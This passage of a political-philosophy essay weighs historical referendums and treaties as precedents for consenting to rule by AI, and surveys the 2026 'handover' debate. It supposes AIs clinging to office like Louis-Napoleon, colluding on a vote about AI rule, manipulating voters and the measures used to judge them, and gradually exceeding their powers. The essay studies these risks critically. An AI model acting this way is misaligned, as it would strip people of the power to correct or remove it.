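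The same calculation affects which independence votes a state permits. Sanjaume-Calvet argues that central governments mostly agree to a referendum when they expect independence to lose, as David Cameron did with Scotland. Separatists acting alone have an incentive to hold votes they expect to win, and among the 37 leverage votes they lost only the two in Quebec. The difference in results between the two groups therefore reflects who called the vote more than how popular independence was.

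The record of votes on giving up authority probably makes people look more willing than they are, because a government that fears a No can use parliament instead or not ask, and its people's reluctance then goes unrecorded. The effect of this selection on the coerced share is harder to guess. Conquerors sometimes hold a vote because they need to look legitimate, which adds coerced votes to the record, but many have held none.

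Organizers sometimes misjudge how people will vote. David Cameron called the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership expecting to win, and resigned after losing it. When an organizer loses a vote and respects the result, that is among the best evidence that people had the power to refuse.

### Votes since 2012

Several recent independence votes produced large majorities but have not led to independence. In September 2017 about 93 percent of voters in Iraqi Kurdistan chose independence, and within weeks Iraqi troops had retaken the disputed city of Kirkuk. In Catalonia the next month, about 90 percent voted Yes on a turnout of 43 percent. Spain's courts had already suspended the referendum, and police seized ballot boxes during the vote. Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, voted in 2019 with the national government's agreement, and more than 97 percent chose independence. But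 Sanjaume-Calvet points out that the peace settlement did not oblige Papua New Guinea to accept the result, and years later the two sides were still negotiating.

Votes on closer ties with a larger union have been fewer and, when both sides took part, had much narrower margins. In 2017, 97 percent of Puerto Rican voters chose US statehood, but opponents boycotted the vote and turnout was 23 percent. In 2020, without a boycott, statehood got about 52.5 percent. In October 2024, Moldovans approved making EU membership a constitutional goal with just over 50 percent of the vote. Moldova's government accused Russia of paying people to vote No, so outside interference does not always favor giving authority away.

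In December 2023 Venezuela held a referendum on making Essequibo a Venezuelan state. The region covers most of neighboring Guyana. Officials reported that more than 95 percent of voters were in favor. The people of Essequibo could not vote, so even an honest count would have shown only that Venezuelans wanted the land.

Labud and colleagues list Alberta and New Caledonia as places that might vote on separation in 2026. They also note that Ukraine's voters would have to approve any peace agreement that ceded Ukrainian territory to Russia. People living under occupation would have the most at stake and would find it hardest to vote freely.

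## Whether these precedents could authorize rule by AI

A government seeking approval for rule by AI could cite many votes and treaties in which peoples agreed to be ruled. Whether those precedents would help depends on the kind of AI rule, and the people who debated handover in 2026 had several kinds in mind.

### The case for handover

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He says they could be more virtuous and much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with a world that AI itself is changing quickly. He would not hand these decisions to current models. He first wants strong evidence of alignment, meaning that the AIs really have the aims they appear to have, and a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company. He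 also wants them to keep revising their moral views, because he thinks it would be terrible to lock in the values of the 21st century.

One route he finds promising is giving AIs political rights. They could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. He also discussed elected AI officials, such as a "President Claude", on the podcast of Forethought, the research organization where he was a visiting scholar.

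Adelstein answers the charge of disenfranchising people by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital, and that humans who stayed in charge might ignore the interests of those minds. He adds that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also thinks democratic participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions. He points out that we already let representatives decide for us and don't let children vote.

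Those last two comparisons are weak, since voters can dismiss their representatives and children get the vote when they grow up. The point about digital minds is harder to answer. If AIs can suffer, a vote that excluded them could have the same defect as the Texas secession vote of 1861, in which enslaved people had no say. But this is a better argument for protecting AIs than for letting them decide everything.

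Teslo reads the blogger Scott Alexander as favoring a simpler version, in which people would first check that a godlike AI was fully aligned, then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned. It is also unclear who would have to be convinced, since the engineers who tested the AI could not consent for everyone else.

Alexander's version is easiest to accept if the state is only a provider of services such as courts, roads and defense, which might as well be automated if a machine can provide them better. Much of government works this way, and few people would insist that a human process their tax return. But people also use politics to decide which services they want and who should pay for them. Customers can also dismiss a service provider, while people could no longer dismiss their government after a handover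 to AI.

A related argument compares government to driving. According to Mills, supporters say that once self-driving cars are clearly safer, it makes sense for people to drive far less, and that the same goes for other decisions AI makes better than people do. But passengers in a self-driving car still choose where to go.

### Objections and denials

Teslo's main objection is that most of humanity has not consented to a handover. An engineer at a large AI company told her that handover was not the outcome he preferred, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed.

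According to Mills, some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will hand over authority to AI and in many cases should. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI but stay in charge of many others, even if they decide less well than AI would. Executives at rival companies have publicly criticized such a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI.

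Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that he had always argued for governing AI through "legitimate democratic processes". Mowshowitz finds this consistent with Amodei's public record. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

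What Amodei would count as a legitimate process matters more than what he privately thinks. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes him suggesting some form of joint governance by a combination of elected governments, which he said would be "the work of years". Lovely replies that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all, and doubts that any public would approve self-improving AI in a referendum. This prediction may be wrong. Countries also don't normally vote on new technologies, but many do hold votes on changes to who governs, and a handover to AI would be such a change.

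Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out Claude's values. As Lovely points out, Anthropic decides whether to use what they say. The Cobbold inquiry in Borneo likewise recorded opinions without giving anyone the power to refuse.

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handover is "deeply unwanted" but have no better solution. He knows of no alternative that is less bad except not building superintelligence.

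The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Teslo calls the most concrete account of handover, recommends building superintelligence slowly. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The deal is between governments, so its authority would depend on their authority to speak for their peoples. *AI 2040* also warns that even if AI companies succeed in aligning their AIs, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligences for some months and use them to take over. A people that thought it was handing power to an AI might therefore be handing it to whoever gave the AI its instructions.

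Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety support it. If both are roughly right, the views of people in AI safety are a poor guide to what the public would accept. Better polling would help predict a vote but could not replace one, as Crimea showed.

### An argument from precedent

The historical cases could support AI rule through an argument with three premises:

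1. Peoples have validly given up self-government.
2. Rule by an AI could meet the conditions that made their consent valid.
3. Consent that meets those conditions authorizes the ruler.

The first premise is true only in a weak form. Peoples have validly joined larger democracies and pooled some of their powers, but they usually kept a vote. The table ranks four precedents by how closely they resemble a handover in which people could no longer remove their ruler.

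| Precedent, closest first | What matches | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland's Commission, 1934 | An elected legislature peacefully gave up all its powers to appointed administrators | Britain promised to restore self-government, and its own elected ministers oversaw the Commission |
| The Napoleonic votes | Voters approved a ruler whom they would find hard to remove | He already held power, and he depended on other people to carry out his orders |
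| The Saar, 1935 | Voters used a sound ballot to join a state that would not allow them another free vote | They were mainly choosing a country, and opponents could flee abroad |
| Pooled sovereignty in the EU | States gave common institutions the power to overrule them | Every member keeps a vote and can leave |

The two closest precedents involve the weakest consent. Newfoundland's prime minister had promised to ask the voters first and did not, and the Bonapartes would very likely have kept power however people voted. Consent was stronger in the Saar and much stronger in the EU. Four cases can't establish a rule, but it is plausible that people who are free to refuse seldom give up the power to remove their rulers. The Saar is a partial exception, though most of its voters were motivated more by wanting to be German than by wanting a dictatorship.

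Something can happen without a precedent, as Avignon's union with France did. But someone who wants to authorize AI rule can't rely on the first premise alone and must also show that the conditions for valid consent could be met in a new kind of case.

### A vote after the AI exists

A vote for AI rule would mean little if people had no reasonable alternative. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* summarizes a similar argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar about online platforms. He argues that using them doesn't count as consent, even though nobody forces people to, because daily life now depends on them so heavily that avoiding them is no longer a reasonable option.

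The same problem would be worse with a superintelligence. If companies had already built several, voters might be choosing between rule by a fairly trustworthy AI and a dangerous contest among the others. Many would sensibly choose the AI's rule. Their position would resemble Capua's if nobody connected with the winning AI had caused the danger. But if its makers had helped to cause it, they would be more like England in 1707, which offered the Scots relief from a threat England had made to their trade.

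The best reply is to hold the vote early and include waiting as an option. The slowdown in *AI 2040* would help, because waiting is only a real option if someone can enforce it. Norway is a good precedent because it refused to join the European Community in 1972 and was able to reconsider the question in 1994. Voters could likewise reconsider a No to AI rule, but they might not be able to reverse a Yes.

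Adelstein thinks humans will probably not make most of the important decisions in the long run, because AIs will be far more capable. If he is right, a No vote would only delay the handover. The delay could still be worthwhile, because it would give people time to learn more and to bargain over the terms, as the Danes did in 1992.

### Keeping a vote that counts

Voters who joined another state usually kept a vote in it, and humans could formally keep theirs under AI rule. Adelstein cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the figure literally. If each mind had one vote, humans would together have about one in a quadrillion votes.

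The people of Ostrey, the invented island that joined a democracy, had 1 percent of the votes, but they could hope to find allies, and the mainland could not manufacture voters. Digital minds may be easy to copy, so whoever controlled enough computers could create enough supporters to win an election.

One reply is to limit the weight of AI votes. The European Parliament is a precedent, since it gives small countries more seats than their populations warrant. A constitution could go further and reserve half the seats for humans. But humans could then block any law, so they would not have handed over final authority, and Adelstein would object that they might use their veto to neglect digital minds.

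Another reply is that people could elect an AI to an office with a fixed term. If voters could remove it at the next election, they would keep their self-government and would need no precedent for giving it up. But the AI might use its powers to stay in office after its term ended, as Louis-Napoleon did. To prevent this, voters would have to keep the army, the police and the AI's electricity supply under someone else's control.

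### Who would be asked

There has never been a worldwide electorate. In historical votes, only the people of one territory took part, and even then the choice of boundaries could decide the result, as it did in the British Cameroons. A superintelligence that governed one large country would affect everyone, so it is hard to justify letting only that country's people vote.

Suppose the whole world voted as a single unit. China and India have more than a third of the world's people, and a hundred small countries could all vote No and still lose. Many of them would regard the result as foreign rule. Rousseau's point about dissenters also applies, since the peoples of the world have never agreed to be bound by a global majority.

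Suppose instead that every country had to approve, as with an EU treaty. If each of the UN's 193 members had a 95 percent chance of voting Yes, and the votes were independent, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 20,000. Real votes would influence one another, so the odds would be better, but a single refusal would still stop the handover. Its supporters would then be tempted to go ahead without the countries that refused.

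The best reply is to let each country decide for itself and exempt those that decline. Denmark's opt-outs show that such exemptions can last for decades. They worked because Denmark could keep its own currency without stopping other countries from using the euro. A country that refused AI rule would still have neighbors governed by a superintelligence. It might end up like Norway, which adopts EU rules without having a vote on them, or in a much weaker position.

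In *Lecture II*, Lazar (2024) makes a similar objection to the idea that users authorize the platforms they join. Those who consent also decide for those who dissent. This happens in every majority vote, and people tolerate it partly because the losers can try again, but it is much harder to justify if there will be no later vote.

### Judging the candidate

Neutral supervisors have to be independent of everyone who wants to win. This was fairly easy in Schleswig, because four countries that claimed none of the land could supply the commissioners. It would probably be harder in a vote on AI rule, because by then officials might rely on AI, the candidate, to keep the electoral rolls, voters might rely on it for news, and both campaigns might use it to write their arguments.

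Having people count paper ballots by hand would protect the count, but voters could still be pressured or manipulated during the campaign. The count in the Saar was excellent, but opponents had feared for their jobs during the campaign. An AI might not need threats. If it could persuade people far better than any human, voters might be unable to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

Adelstein suggests requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, with human and AI investigators checking that they had not colluded. This resembles a commission with members from several countries and would make it harder for one company to cheat. But on a vote about whether AIs should rule, all the AIs might want the same answer, as if every commissioner in Schleswig had been German.

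Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. He imagines a superintelligence that has authority only over specified matters, that humans can override and must periodically reauthorize, and that is at least trying to do its job. Even so, he finds that it fails four of his six tests because of the gap in ability between it and humans.

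Rost's comparison with central banks explains why. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can question its head, see whether inflation is on target, and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. With a superintelligence, all of them would weaken together, because each depends on humans' ability to judge the AI's performance without its help.

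One could object that a theory built on human understanding will obviously exclude a ruler whom humans can't understand. Rost replies that his tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't designed to fail every unelected body. This only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever pass the tests. Rost also concedes that if a superintelligence's reasoning is hidden but not beyond human understanding, better research tools might solve the problem.

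In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) sets a standard that would be easier to meet. He thinks a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power are using their power legitimately, but need not follow every technical detail. An AI that published its rules and evidence might meet this standard on many questions.

A trial period could help too, since people can judge results they could not have predicted. The Saar is again the precedent. An appointed commission governed it for 15 years before voters decided whether to keep that arrangement, and only about 9 percent chose to. But Rost points out that a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. Someone would also have to decide when the AI had passed the trial. Britain never defined when Newfoundland would be "self-supporting", so it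 was free to decide when to restore self-government.

### A way back

Adelstein wants an early handover to be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. This is sensible, but a convention can restore human government only if some people still know how to govern. Britain still had such people when it left the EU, though it lacked trade negotiators. Newfoundland, however, had closed the legislature that could have asked for self-government back.

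Human institutions would probably decay faster under an AI that did their work better. A country could slow this by having human officials run some departments every year, as pilots practice landing without the autopilot. This would be expensive, and voters might object to paying for worse government. But without such practice, the right to leave could become unusable, as the Soviet republics' constitutional right to secede was for decades.

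An expiry date is a stronger safeguard than a right to withdraw. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, an official with emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war in 16 days and resigned. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among them, and would have suffered for refusing to leave. Those conditions did not last, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. An AI more capable than all its overseers together would not meet those conditions even at the start.

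The remaining option is to transfer power in stages, so that people can halt the process before they lose the ability to. The EU treaties are the best precedent, because adding to the Union's powers requires a new treaty, which any member can refuse. Rost describes three ways an AI's powers could grow anyway. Legislatures might keep delegating because the AI performs so well, the AI might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards, or the limits on its powers might be too vague to enforce.

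Procedural checks do not always prevent this. EU rules let national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to the member states. In 2012, enough of them objected to meet the required threshold for the first time, over a proposed law on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because governments did not support it enough, not because it accepted the objection. Rost notes that the Commission could legally have gone ahead.

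### Nowhere outside

When earlier transfers went wrong, people could usually go to another country. Victor Hugo left France after the coup of 1851, and some of Hitler's opponents from the Saar ended up in Paraguay. Other states could also put pressure on the new rulers. They made Yugoslavia withdraw from Carinthia, sent troops to East Timor, and refused for 50 years to recognize the annexation of the Baltic states.

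Outside powers often did nothing, or helped the stronger side, as in West New Guinea. But a people under a worldwide AI government would have no outside power to turn to. This may be the most important difference, because several of the other safeguards depended on outsiders, including Schleswig's commission, which could be neutral only because it came from elsewhere.

Adelstein's proposal that humans keep the solar system would give them some refuge. It resembles the guarantees in the Scottish and Māori treaties, which also reserved something for the weaker side, but later parliaments were able to weaken the guarantees in both treaties. How well a guarantee protects the weaker side depends on how well it can be enforced, and humans would have to enforce this one against a superintelligence.

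Several AIs under separate governments could check one another, which Rost thinks might reduce the risk of a single failure. The precedent is the ordinary system of states, which has had many wars. Small countries have sometimes survived between large ones by playing them off against each other, and have sometimes been divided up, as the Baltic states were in 1939.

### What consent would give the AI

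The third premise is that if a vote on AI rule met every condition, it would authorize the AI. But "authorize" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being justified in issuing and enforcing orders, having the power to impose duties on people, and having a right to rule. An AI that managed a dam might be justified in closing a road during a flood, even if nobody had voted for it, but that would not give it a right to rule the people who use the road.

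Good performance is therefore not enough, and Lazar explicitly rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone the right to exercise power. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with efficiency, expertise or public acceptance. So an AI would not be legitimate just because people liked it.

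Adelstein compares giving humans a veto over a superintelligence to giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but people disagree about what government is for, and someone who loses a political argument has not necessarily made a mistake.

He has a stronger argument. If AI rule would benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a vote, the benefit might outweigh the loss. This argument may be a good one, but it doesn't depend on consent, so historical votes can't support it. Someone who holds this view should favor handover even if people voted against it, which is close to what the French official in the Rhineland meant when he equated the will of peoples with their interests.

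Those who do think consent matters disagree about how long a single act of consent remains valid. Lazar argues that authorization, like consent, has to be informed and public, and that people can withdraw it. Philip Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, requires that citizens share equally in controlling what the state does, not that each of them consent. On his view, even a unanimous vote for AI rule would not make it legitimate the next day if the voters had given up their control.

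Voters could examine an AI's aims before approving it, but if the AI revises its values, as Adelstein prefers, those aims might be quite different 20 years later. Their consent would resemble that of the French voters who approved Louis-Napoleon's constitution before he had written it. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled out this kind of open-ended consent when it held that the EU may not decide on its own powers.

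He would answer that fixed values are worse, and that people already leave the future to generations whose values they can't predict. But each generation can change its government through elections without permission from the one before. An AI that ruled indefinitely would govern people who had never been asked to consent. The original vote would give it no more authority over them than the chiefs' signatures at Levuka gave Britain over Fijians born under its rule.
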